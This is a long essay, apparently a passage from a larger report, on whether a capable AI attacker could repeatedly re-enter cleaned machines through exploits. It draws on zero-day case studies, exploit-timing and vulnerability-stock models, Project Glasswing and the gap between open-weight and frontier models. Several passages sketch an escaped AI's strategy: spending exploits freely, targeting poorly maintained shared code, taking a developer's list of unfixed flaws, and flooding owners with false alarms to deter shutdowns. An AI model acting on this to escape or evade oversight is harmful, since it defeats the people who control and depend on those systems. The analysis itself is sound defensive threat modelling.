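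Taking a machine offline protects it from outside attack but also cuts off its users. Most of these sites would probably have been fine if they had stayed online that day. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that by October 22, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack despite millions of attempts. The owners couldn't have known this when they decided to shut down. Someone skilled enough could also exploit the flaws. SC Media UK reports that the security firm Trail of Bits had built, and kept private, an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary server configurations. If an attacker had had an exploit that good, the shutdowns would have been well worth the disruption.

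Owners can tolerate an occasional shutdown of a few hours. If serious flaws became public every week, few banks or railways could keep shutting down in response, and an attacker would do considerable damage just by causing the shutdowns.

### Flaws that nobody has reported

Until somebody on the defending side learns of the flaw, there is no patch to install, no filter rule to add and no reason to go offline. Wiley points out that CISA's directive doesn't cover flaws without a patch.

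An attacker can use a zero-day until the maker releases a fix, and then for the length of the patch lag. Suppose an attacker secretly uses a flaw for 100 days before the fix appears, and the owner then takes 43 days to install the fix. Cutting the lag to three days reduces the attacker's total time from 143 days to 103, and cutting it to zero still leaves 100.

The PHP flaws show how long the first part can be. Krebs reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found at least one of the two in every PHP version of the past decade. Anyone who had discovered them in 2020 and could exploit them reliably might have kept breaking back into fully updated servers for six years.

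An update occasionally closes a hole the vendor didn't know about, as Apple probably did by accident to one of NSO's exploits in 2019. Owners who update often will have more such luck, but they can't plan on it. Fast patching does reliably take n-days away from the attacker, so getting back into a well-kept machine requires a zero-day each time.

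## What changes once defenders know

A zero-day works only while defenders don't know about it, and each use gives them a chance to find out. A break-in leaves traces, such as an odd connection in a log or an account that nobody remembers creating. If investigators follow these traces back to the flaw, the software's maker can fix it, and the exploit then fails on every updated machine, including machines the attacker never touched. This is *exploit burn*, the loss of an exploit's value once someone notices its use. An attacker with a durable implant takes this risk once per eviction, while an attacker without one also takes it after every restart.

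### How one exploit burned

In late February 2026, Cisco disclosed a zero-day in its Catalyst SD-WAN Controller, which manages the connections between a company's offices, data centers and cloud services. Cisco Talos, the company's research team, attributed the attacks to a group it calls UAT-8616 and found evidence that the attacks began in 2023 or earlier. According to CyberScoop's *Cisco zero-day under ongoing attack by persistent threat group*, the Five Eyes intelligence partners had identified the exploitation in late 2025, so customers went at least two months without a warning or a patch.

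Talos also published a list of the traces UAT-8616 leaves and rules for software that recognizes attack traffic, and it pointed customers to a guide for securing the product. An organization that the group had never attacked could now check its logs for those traces.

While studying the February flaw, researchers at the security company Rapid7 found another in the same part of the software and reported it to Cisco on March 9. In early May, Cisco learned that UAT-8616 was exploiting this flaw too. Cisco released a patch on May 14, 66 days after Rapid7's report.

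UAT-8616 was using another zero-day at most about ten weeks after losing the first. The group returned to the same product, but not necessarily to the same machines, because it isn't clear whether the May victims had already cleaned up after the February flaw. If UAT-8616 first used the new flaw in the spring, a patch within a few weeks of Rapid7's report might have come in time to prevent the attacks.

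Poireault (2026) reports in *Cisco Vulnerability Exploited Months Before Disclosure, Google Warns* that Cisco disclosed another flaw in the product line in early June, and that attackers had exploited it since March. Palmer (2026) describes yet another flaw, from October, in *Critical Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Zero-Day Under Active Exploitation*. Later that month, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Cisco SD-WAN Zero-Day Exploitation Tied to Volt Typhoon's 'Silent Train' Network* that investigators had connected the exploitation of the February flaw to a relay network used by Volt Typhoon, the group that lost the KV-botnet in 2024.

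Disclosure can make things worse for owners who don't patch. *Frequently asked questions about the continued exploitation of Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN vulnerabilities*, from Tenable, counts ten more groups that began attacking these Cisco systems after exploit code became public. Talos considers them distinct from UAT-8616. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites older research by Arora and colleagues, who found that disclosing a flaw and releasing its patch both make attacks more frequent in the short run. The original attacker no longer has exclusive use of the exploit, but the exploit still works as an n-day against owners who are slow to patch. Disclosure therefore hurts an attacker much more if it needs one well-kept system than if any server will do.

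### How long exploited zero-days stay secret

Some recent zero-days lasted a long time before defenders went public.

| Product | First known exploitation | Disclosure or patch | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco SD-WAN Controller | 2023 or earlier | February 2026 | 3 years |
| Dell RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines | Mid-2024 | February 2026 | 20 months |
| Cisco SD-WAN Manager | March 2026 | June 2026 | 3 months |
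| Oracle E-Business Suite | August 2025 | Weeks later | Weeks |

Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026) describe the Dell case in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT* and suspect a Chinese group. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) describe the Oracle case in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, in which criminals extorted money from many companies at once. The criminals announced themselves by emailing the victims' executives, while spies have good reason to stay quiet.

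Averages are harder to interpret. The usual reference is a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. The attacks lasted 312 days on average, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) calculated a median of only 7.6 days from the first evidence of exploitation to the first evidence of a patch, for 59 flaws where the patch came later.

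Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's figure is closer to the time a fix takes after discovery, so it doesn't mean that attackers now lose zero-days 40 times faster. For 50 of the 59 flaws, the count starts when a catalog listed the flaw as exploited, so somebody had already noticed the attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy acknowledge this, and add that the patch date is often the date when a distributor such as Red Hat released its version of a fix. For the five flaws whose first evidence came directly from a decoy or similar sensor, the median was 22.7 days, but five cases are too few to conclude much.

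Both studies miss the zero-days that nobody has caught. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, of which 14 affected edge devices, the routers and security appliances at the border of a network. They think 14 is an undercount, because most of these devices can't run the software that would detect an attack.

The longest times that attackers have kept exploits secret are probably a poor guide for an AI that keeps coming back. UAT-8616 kept its exploit secret while its victims didn't know they were under attack. After a cleanup, the owner is watching the machine the attacker wants to get back into. The Triangulation attackers used their iPhone exploits for years, but lost them within months after Kaspersky's researchers began waiting for the next infection.

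### A model of when to spend an exploit

If using an exploit may destroy it, the attacker has a reason to save it for an important occasion. But an unused exploit can also become worthless, because someone else may find the flaw or an update may happen to remove it. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned this trade-off into a small model with two survival probabilities:

- S, which they call Stealth, is the chance that an exploit still works in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
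- P, which they call Persistence, is the chance that it still works in the next period if the attacker doesn't use it.

Their "Persistence" describes how long an exploit stays usable while it is held unused, and has nothing to do with keeping control of a machine.

In each period the attacker sees what it could gain that day, but it knows only the odds for later periods. Its policy is a threshold: use the exploit if the stakes are at least T, and otherwise wait. Let q be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, G the average gain when they do, and w the discount on gains that come one period later. The value V of holding the exploit is then

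V = q × (G + w × S × V) + (1 − q) × w × P × V

The first part covers periods in which the attacker uses the exploit, gains G and keeps the exploit with probability S. The second part covers periods in which it waits. Solving for V gives

V = qG / (1 − wP + qw(P − S))

In Axelrod and Iliev's example, the roll of a die sets the stakes, so they are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. With w = 0.9 and P = 0.8, the best policy depends on S as follows.

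| Chance of surviving a use (S) | Best threshold | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 1 (always use it) | 12.5 |

An exploit that is likely to survive being used is worth more, and an attacker has less reason to save it. A high P gives the attacker more reason to wait for a better occasion, since the exploit is likely to stay usable if unused. The paper advises defenders that quiet periods are a bad measure of their own vulnerability, because an attacker may be saving an exploit for later.

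The attacker should use the exploit when the stakes today exceed the expected loss from using it. Using it lowers its chance of survival from P to S, so the expected loss is w(P − S)V. For S = 0.4, this is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.8, or about 2.1, so the attacker waits for stakes of at least 3.

### Spending exploits again and again

An attacker that relies on re-entry can't be as selective about when to use an exploit. After each cleanup, it must either use the exploit or stay locked out of the machine while it waits for a better occasion. If the machine is worth about the same to it every day, the stakes are constant, and Axelrod and Iliev find that the attacker should then use the exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible.

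The model therefore doesn't rule out re-entry, but it gives a rough idea of how many exploits re-entry would use up. Let S now be the chance that an exploit survives one return, not one year. An exploit then lasts for 1/(1 − S) returns on average. An attacker that keeps a machine for 17 days and takes one day to get back makes about 20 returns a year, so it needs about 20 × (1 − S) new exploits a year. That is two if S is 0.9, 10 if S is 0.5, and 18 if S is 0.1.

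S depends on the target as well as the exploit, and Axelrod and Iliev expect it to be lower against a careful owner. An owner who has just finished a cleanup and is recording all traffic would probably push the attacker toward the high end of that range. The numbers get worse for the attacker if one fix closes several flaws it was saving.

Using an exploit on many machines also makes the flaw more likely to be discovered. If each break-in has a 1% chance of leading investigators to the flaw, the exploit has a 37% chance of still being secret after 100 break-ins and about a 1% chance after 440, the number of servers in the PaperCut campaign. A sensible attacker would therefore keep its zero-days for the few systems it can't replace and use n-days, which have little secrecy left to lose, on everything else. In Axelrod and Iliev's account, Chinese military espionage in the early 2010s worked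 partly this way, and it continued despite frequent discovery because many targets hadn't installed patches for known flaws.

### What cheap exploits change

The model assumes that an attacker who loses its exploit has no other. If the attacker can replace it using resources worth C, it loses at most C when defenders discover the exploit, and the threshold for use is at most w(P − S)C. In the example with S = 0.4, suppose a replacement takes resources worth as much as the smallest possible gain, so C = 1. The threshold falls from about 2.1 to at most 0.36, which is below the smallest gain, so the attacker should use the exploit at every opportunity. An AI that builds exploits easily would have little reason to be careful with any one of them, provided it can find flaws just as easily.

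When flaws are easier to find, a stockpile also becomes less durable, because others find the same flaws. Axelrod and Iliev expected this from the growing market for zero-days: as more people search, P falls, so owners use their exploits sooner and the price drops. In 2013 they could still point out that people had independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of certain browser flaws within three years. Geenens (2026) argues in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* that AI is now shortening the life of secret flaws in this way. This is a security vendor executive's opinion, but the PHP flaws support it, since researchers at several companies found them within a short time of each other after the code had been public for years.

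An attacker with ten unused exploits would still have about nine after three years if 98% survived each year, but only about one if half did. An AI facing defenders with similar tools would have to keep producing exploits instead of relying on a stockpile.

Human attackers who target large numbers of machines seem to replace their exploits only when they have to. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* describes how such an attacker decides when a new exploit is worth the work. Income from an old exploit shrinks as owners patch, while a new one reaches another group of unpatched machines. Activity therefore comes in bursts with long quiet stretches between them. If a new exploit takes almost no work, the quiet stretches should get shorter, and owners would lose the respite they provide.

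But even when exploits are easier to obtain, an attacker loses more than the exploit when the owner discovers it. The owner also learns that someone wants access to the machine, and can respond with measures that work against exploits nobody has written yet.

### What an alerted owner can add

A patch closes one flaw. The measures below do more, to varying degrees, and defenders have to maintain all of them for as long as the attacker might return.

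| Measure | What it stops | What it costs to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | No exploit directly, but it shortens the hold time and burns exploits sooner | Staff to check alerts, and storage for records |
| Separated networks | Spread from the entry point, unless the attacker can also cross the boundary | Slower work, and constant requests for exceptions |
| Fewer exposed services | All direct attacks from outside on the services removed | Lost convenience, and regular searches for forgotten services |
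| Rebuilt machines | The current intrusion, but not the next exploit for the same software | Downtime, and clean copies that the attacker can't reach |
| Disconnection | All attacks over the connection that the owner cuts | The service itself |

**Monitoring** can have the largest effect on the attacker's share of control. If the attacker holds the system for 14 days, the median in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), and needs one day to get back in, it has control 93% of the time. If monitoring lets the owner cut the hold to four hours, the attacker's share falls to 14%, even with equally good exploits.

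Some checks for a new break-in need people to do them. Cisco Talos, for example, told customers to manually review every event in which a new device joins the SD-WAN control system, comparing its time and address with company records. Lists of known bad addresses and files take much less work to use, but Kutscher warns that they are no longer enough on their own, because attackers change their servers and write custom malware. Monitoring for unusual behavior catches a wider class of attacks, because an attacker has to do something with the machine after breaking in, whatever exploit it used. An AI that wants computing power would find that activity hard to disguise as normal work.

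**Separating networks** limits what an attacker gains from a successful break-in. In 2012, an attack that Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the systems that ran its critical infrastructure were unaffected because they were on isolated networks. Mandiant also recommends isolating hypervisors and other management systems, and disconnecting them from the company's normal accounts, so that one stolen administrator account doesn't give access to everything.

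An attacker can still use exploits to cross a boundary, but it then needs more of them working at the same time. If it has a working exploit for each layer half the time, it can get through three independent layers only an eighth of the time. Fixing any one flaw breaks the chain. Phone and browser makers have layered their defenses this way for years. Charrier and colleagues found that several attacks on phones in 2025 needed three or more flaws, and that browsers accounted for less than 10% of exploited zero-days, a historic low. They take this as a sign that hardening works, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding.

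**Removing exposed services** is the most thorough protection short of disconnection, because an outsider can't exploit a flaw in a program they can't reach. An owner can often move an administration page to a private network with little effort or expense. This doesn't work for services that must be public, such as a bank's website or a mail server, and these are often the targets that an attacker can't replace. New exposed services also appear as employees set them up and suppliers ask for remote access, so someone has to keep checking for them.

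**Rebuilding** by itself does the least to prevent re-entry, because it leaves undiscovered flaws in place. It helps more if the owner also changes the software. Switching to a competing product makes every exploit for the old one useless on that machine, along with what the attacker has learned about the owner's setup. But the new product has its own flaws, and few organizations could change suppliers after every incident.

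As with Duqu 2.0, restoring machines one at a time does little good while the attacker is still in the network. Mandiant advises organizations to keep a separate recovery environment, where staff can clean and check systems before putting them back into use. Backups need similar protection because ransomware groups now deliberately target them.

### Disconnection

An owner who can't find out how the attacker gets in can still disconnect the machine from the network. This works against every kind of exploit, including those for unknown flaws, as long as the attacker has no other route to the machine. It also lets investigators search for the flaw without time pressure, because the attacker can't destroy evidence in the meantime.

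How much an attacker loses from a shutdown depends on its goal. An AI that uses a server for computing power loses all of that power and gains nothing from the owner's loss. An attacker that wants to disrupt a hospital or a port gets part of what it wants. If it returns 20 times a year and the owner shuts the service down for two days each time, the service is offline for 40 days a year, or 11% of the time, even if the attacker never stays in control for more than a few minutes.

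Owners have options between staying fully online and shutting down. A factory can cut its connection to the internet and keep its internal network running, and a government office can take down its website while its staff continue to work. These options work better for organizations that planned for them. An organization that has moved its accounts, files and telephones to a cloud provider may not be able to do much without a connection.

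Disconnecting systems is the strongest answer to the claim that an AI attacker could break back in after every cleanup without implants. But the attacker would only need to make owners reluctant to disconnect, for example by causing so many false alarms that managers stop approving shutdowns.

### Repeat intrusions

To measure the rate of repeat intrusions, a study would have to follow organizations that finished a cleanup and count how many were attacked again and how many of those attacks succeeded. Kutscher's recent figures don't measure this rate, though they resemble it. They show that "prior compromise" was the way in for 10% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, and for 30% of the ransomware cases, up from 15% the year before.

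In these cases one criminal group breaks in, often with a simple trick such as a fake browser update, and hands its access to another group. The median time for the handover was 22 seconds, too short for a cleanup in between, so most of these cases are a single intrusion involving two groups. The cases also come from Mandiant's own clients, who are not a random sample of organizations.

The figures do support a narrower conclusion, that dismissing an alert about a minor infection is risky. Mandiant advises treating such an infection as an early sign of a major one, because the follow-up may begin before anyone has looked at the alert. OpenAI's on-call staff made this kind of mistake with the first alert about the package server.

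The evidence that attackers return after a real cleanup comes from individual cases, such as the agents on OpenAI's package server and the group that broke into one think tank three times. These cases show that a cleanup doesn't always discourage a capable attacker that wants something specific. They are weak evidence of how likely such an attacker is to succeed, because failed attempts against well-defended organizations rarely make the news.

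### What defenders don't know

All of this depends on how much the defenders understand, which is often little. Mandiant says that many organizations keep their logs for only 90 days, while intruders using BRICKSTORM stay for more than a year on average. By the time such an organization discovers the intrusion, the record of how it began is gone. Some attackers also delete logs. The organization can still remove the implant and rebuild the machine, but it can't close a hole it hasn't identified, so the exploit still works after the intrusion has ended.

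Knowing about the flaw may not be enough either. Cisco's February patch left the neighboring flaw open, and outside researchers had to find it. Talos also reports that the other groups attacking Cisco's product since March used previously disclosed flaws in a new way. Defenders looking only for the old signs could have missed these attacks.

Defenders are also vulnerable in the time between the discovery of an exploited flaw and its disclosure. Governments and makers have good reasons to keep the flaw secret while they prepare a fix, since disclosure brings in other attackers, but until they disclose it, most owners have no reason to be alert. In the Cisco case, only a few officials and engineers knew about the flaw for at least two months, during which the attacker could still use its exploit against everyone else.

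Alertness probably also fades. Extra monitoring takes staff away from other work, temporary restrictions annoy people, and after six quiet months a manager will ask whether either is still necessary. An attacker with a safe place to wait could hold off until the owner goes back to old habits, and may then regain most of the chances to break back in that it lost when the defenders learned from earlier break-ins.

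However, if the attacker stays away for six months between 17-day holds, it controls the machine less than 9% of the time. That may be enough to steal documents occasionally, but it falls far short of the strong form of the claim, in which the attacker returns so quickly that losing the machine hardly matters.

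## Whether the supply of vulnerabilities runs out

An attacker that relies on breaking back in uses up flaws, because defenders fix many of the ones it exploits. It can continue indefinitely only if it finds new flaws at least as fast as it loses old ones. Software makers are also using AI to find and fix flaws that no attacker has exploited yet. Security researchers were already debating twenty years ago whether such work can exhaust the supply.

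### Sparse or dense

Fixing one flaw takes away a tenth of an attacker's options if the program has ten exploitable flaws, but almost none if it has ten thousand. In the second case, publishing the flaw may even do harm, because attackers can use it against owners who are slow to patch. In 2014, the security researchers Dan Geer and Bruce Schneier both asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Geer proposed that the US government buy newly found flaws at ten times the going price and publish them all. The plan makes sense only if flaws are sparse, because otherwise sellers would always have more to sell.

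In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla used vulnerability records to check whether the supply of flaws in a product runs out. If it does, people should find fewer flaws as the product gets older. He saw no clear sign of this in several operating systems, and doubted that hunting for flaws was worth the effort.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced 140 flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, reported over seven and a half years, back to the versions that introduced them. About 62% were already present when the study period began, and people reported these old flaws less often over time. But the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years, even though OpenBSD's developers check their code unusually carefully.

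The best-known flaw that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview has since found in OpenBSD was 27 years old, according to Geenens, so it was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. A falling rate of discovery may therefore show only that one way of searching has found most of the flaws it can. A better method can still find many more in a program that seemed to have few left.

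### How often two people find the same flaw

Researchers can also estimate the supply from rediscovery, which is when separate teams find the same flaw. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws, so its 50 are presumably about a quarter of all the flaws, which would put the total at about 200. More overlap would mean a smaller supply.

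Two 2017 estimates of how often someone else finds the same vulnerability within a year differ by a factor of about three. RAND studied a private zero-day collection and estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and Android, and estimated that between 15% and 20% are discovered independently at least twice within a year. Half of a stockpile would still be secret after about 12 years at RAND's rate, or after three to four years at the higher rates.

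The gap probably reflects what each study counted. RAND studied flaws that professionals had built exploits for and kept secret, which were presumably harder to find than most. Herr and colleagues used reports to the makers of popular products. Many people search the code of these products, so the easy flaws are reported several times. Easy flaws can also skew the two-team calculation, which assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and so underestimates the supply if both teams mainly find the easy ones.

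AI could lead searchers to the same vulnerabilities more often, even if the supply isn't shrinking, because many searchers now use the same few models. Constantin reports that the security firm Calif found the first of the two PHP flaws in August 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some weeks later, the team at Wiz independently found both flaws using the same model and one of Google's.

### A stock that fills and drains

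A simple model shows how the supply responds to faster fixing. Let *a* be the number of usable flaws that new code adds to a system each year, where "usable" means that an outsider can take control with them. Let *r* be the rate at which defenders remove flaws. The stock S then changes according to

dS/dt = a − rS

and settles at the level where additions and removals balance:

S = a/r

A flaw survives 1/r years on average, so r = 0.5 means two years and r = 5 means about ten weeks. The rate can be above 1 because defenders also remove flaws that arrived earlier in the same year. The lifetimes that Ozment and Schechter measured in OpenBSD correspond to an r of about 0.27 at most.

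With 20 new flaws a year, the stock settles at 40 if r is 0.5 and at 4 if r is 5. If defenders raise r from 0.5 to 5, the stock falls from 40 to about 14 in three months and to 7 in six.

The attacker has to search longer when there are fewer flaws to find. Suppose it takes 120 days on average to find any particular flaw and stops searching once it finds one. It then needs 3 days on average if there are 40 flaws, and 30 days if there are 4. The table adds the 17-day holds and four-hour exploit building from the earlier examples.

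| Case | New flaws per year | Removal rate | Stock | Search time | Attacker's share of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow removal | 20 | 0.5 | 40 | 3 days | 84% |
| Removal ten times faster | 20 | 5 | 4 | 30 days | 36% |
| Attacker also searches ten times faster | 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 days | 84% |
| Fast removal, but ten times as many new flaws | 200 | 5 | 40 | 3 days | 84% |

If AI speeds up both sides equally, the attacker takes as long as before to find a flaw. Defenders gain only if the rate at which they remove flaws grows by a larger factor than the attacker's search speed and the flow of new flaws combined.

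If flaws come and go at random, even a system with an average of 4 usable flaws has none less than 2% of the time. Defenders would need an r of about 50, with the average flaw gone within about a week, to keep the system free of usable flaws two-thirds of the time. Many owners install fixes too slowly for that. Even if makers fixed each new flaw on the day they shipped it, but owners took 43 days to install the fix, each system would still have 2.4 usable flaws on average, and the attacker wouldn't have to search for them because the fixes would reveal them.

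The model treats all flaws as equally easy to find. In practice, defenders find the easy ones first, so the four that remain would be harder than average and the search could take much longer than 30 days.

### Finding is now faster than fixing

Project Glasswing is the largest public attempt to deplete the supply of vulnerabilities. Anthropic started it in April 2026, giving about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% were also as serious as the model had rated them.

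Anthropic had reported far fewer of these flaws, 530 serious ones, to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Before reporting a flaw, someone has to reproduce it and check that it isn't already fixed. The maintainers, often volunteers, then have to design the repair. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

The backlog remained about five months into the project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, or 1.6% of the findings. At that higher pace, defenders would remove about 4% of the findings a year, compared with 50% in the model's slow case.

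That comparison is probably too harsh. Some findings will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, and many are minor. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The ledger also leaves out what the partner organizations fixed in their own products. But even if only a quarter of the findings were worth fixing, the rate would still be only about 15% a year. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and criticized Anthropic for withholding the details that would let others check its numbers.

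Organizations that own their code can work much faster. Users of Anthropic's tool for companies fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with a less capable model, which Anthropic attributes mainly to their repairing their own software. How fast flaws are removed therefore depends heavily on who maintains the program, and an attacker would do well to look in code that many companies use but few people maintain.

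A flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is as useful to an attacker as one that nobody has found. A list of thousands of such flaws would be even more useful, because the attacker wouldn't have to search for them. An AI that escaped from a company with such a list might take all or part of it.

### What the next model finds in the same code

Firefox is the best public example of a newer model searching code that an earlier model had already searched. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, a search with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. Two versions later, after a first search with Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271. Some of the difference may come from a wider search, but the earlier model and Firefox's own security team, which had been searching for years, had clearly not come close to finding all the flaws.

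Mozilla nevertheless expects defenders to win. It found no type of flaw that people can discover but Mythos Preview can't, and no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla also argues that the number of defects is finite in a program like Firefox, which people designed in separate parts so that they could understand it. Until now, an attacker could spend months of expert work finding the one flaw that the defenders' automatic tools had missed. That advantage shrinks if machines can find everything that experts can.

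The argument is plausible for a browser with a well-funded team. But even a finite supply of defects may never run out if new code keeps adding more. Mozilla also notes that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, in which case the number of flaws might grow as fast as the ability to find them.

Mozilla's prediction would be easy to test. If a better model put similar effort into searching the code that Mythos Preview had already covered and found almost no serious vulnerabilities, that would be strong evidence that the supply can run low. No one seems to have published the results of such a search yet.

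The evidence from other software is mixed. The PHP flaws had been in the code for about a decade when Calif found them. If PHP was among the projects that Anthropic had scanned by May, either Mythos Preview missed the flaws or they were still in the queue. Calif used only models that anyone could buy, and said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. It also doubted that any current model can find "all bugs" from simple prompts. In October 2026, half a year after Glasswing began, the makers of GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage their program code, fixed a very serious flaw that could give outsiders control of a server. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that it affected 12 years of releases.

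### More flaws found, and more fixed

Totals for all software can't show whether vulnerabilities are running out, because a jump in discoveries could mean either that defenders are depleting the supply quickly or that the supply is enormous. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives the main figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report. Disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers also exploited more flaws, up from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in 2026.

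Google's researchers found that 50% of the flaws that AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, which is what an attacker needs for re-entry, compared with 26% of the others. The AI-found flaws were also more often rated medium risk (58% against 28%) and less often low risk (39% against 69%). About 3% of each group was rated above medium, so AI wasn't finding a larger share of the most serious flaws. Google attributes much of the pattern to researchers pointing their AI agents at critical systems, so it may reflect where people search more than which flaws exist.

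Zero-day exploitation rose more slowly, from eight flaws a month to 11, though it jumped to 22 in August. Google thinks most of the growth in exploitation came from attackers turning newly released patches into exploits. So attackers weren't running short of flaws, but they also weren't using large numbers of secret ones. Attackers exploit only about 1% of AI-found flaws, the same share as for flaws in general, so most flaws may be of little use to them.

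Software makers find many of the new flaws themselves. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July 2026 update, compared with 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft fixed a record 622 that month, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). When a maker finds a flaw first, owners who install the fix promptly never face it as a zero-day. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the rise in discoveries to level off, but only after a long time.

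### Whose model is better

An attacker can use only the flaws that it can find and that defenders haven't fixed. Suppose a program has 40 flaws, and defenders use their best model to find and fix the 30 easiest. An attacker whose model can find only the 25 easiest has none left to use, however fast it searches, while one whose model can find the 36 easiest has six. The outcome depends on the difference between the attacker's model and the defenders', and this would also be true if the program had 400 flaws.

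Real searches aren't this orderly, because luck plays a part and models have different strengths. But the example shows how a program can be safe from one attacker and vulnerable to another on the same day.

Criminals who can't get reliable access to the best models can use *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's restrictions. The best of these, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as high on hacking tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis from the research group Epoch AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated a lag of four to seven months for slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

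A lag of six and a half months is about 200 days. If searching a program takes 30 days, writing a fix takes two weeks (Anthropic's average for serious flaws) and installing it takes 43 days, defenders have about 110 days left for checking and reporting. That may not be enough, since Glasswing had reported less than a tenth of its findings after 150 days. A lag of four months would leave only about 33 days.

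Defenders have probably lost their head start on most of the Glasswing findings. Lambert judges that GLM-5.3 has reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview alarming in April. If so, anyone who can run it could find many of the same flaws. Not all defenders had the same head start. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to its 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Everyone else had to search with weaker models or wait for others to fix the software they used.

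The consequences so far are milder than some people feared. Before October's wave of disclosures, Lambert argued that releasing Mythos Preview openly in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a disaster. At the end of October, Lambert still mostly held this view but was nervous about it. A usable flaw is also only one part of an attack. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each. But the attacker would still have to get the victim to visit a prepared website, so these exploits are of little use for retaking a server.

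The gap would probably favor the attacker instead if an AI escaped from a leading developer. Such a model might be stronger than anything defenders had used on most of the world's software, so it could find flaws that nobody else could. The OpenAI agents that found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory may be a small example.

The developer would presumably still have its own copy of the model, and far more computing power than the escaped copy. It could search the most important software for the same flaws and report them to the makers. But the makers would still have to check each fix, and owners would take time to install it. It would be much better to search this software with a new model before that model has any chance to escape, and to allow enough time for the fixes to spread. Competition between developers makes it harder to wait that long.

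### Proofs that a type of flaw is absent

A search can miss a flaw that a better model finds later. *Formal verification* avoids this problem. A person or an AI writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, such as never writing outside its own memory, and a simple, trusted checker verifies each step. If the proof is correct and the property rules out a type of flaw, no attacker can find that type of flaw in the program, however good its model.

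Writing such proofs by hand is too laborious for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI could do much of this work, and its mistakes would do little harm because the checking program rejects any proof with a faulty step. In the stock model, a proof brings the number of flaws of one type in one program to zero. The number stays at zero as long as somebody updates the proof whenever the code changes, which should also be much less work with AI.

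A proof covers only what it states. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error might hold only for inputs up to a certain size. A program free of memory errors can still let the wrong person log in. An ordinary server also depends on many programs, each of which would need its own proofs. Proving that a program follows its design doesn't help if the design is weak, for example because it relies on encryption that someone later breaks.

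Verification could still matter a great deal for particular targets. An owner who knows that a capable attacker wants one system could reduce the exposed part to a small program and prove its most important properties. But an attacker who can use any of millions of ordinary servers would run short of targets only after proofs covered most of the common software.

### What keeps the stock from emptying

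New products, including AI products, bring new flaws. Mascellino reports that Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software disclosed in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for coordinating AI agents. Attackers had exploited only a handful, but companies are connecting this software to valuable systems while it is still immature. AI also lets programmers write more code of every kind. If they produce ten times as much with the same number of flaws per line, the stock of flaws returns to 40 despite fast removal, as the last row of the table above shows. Makers can prevent this by having a strong model check new code before they release it. This takes less work than fixing the code later, because no owner has to install anything.

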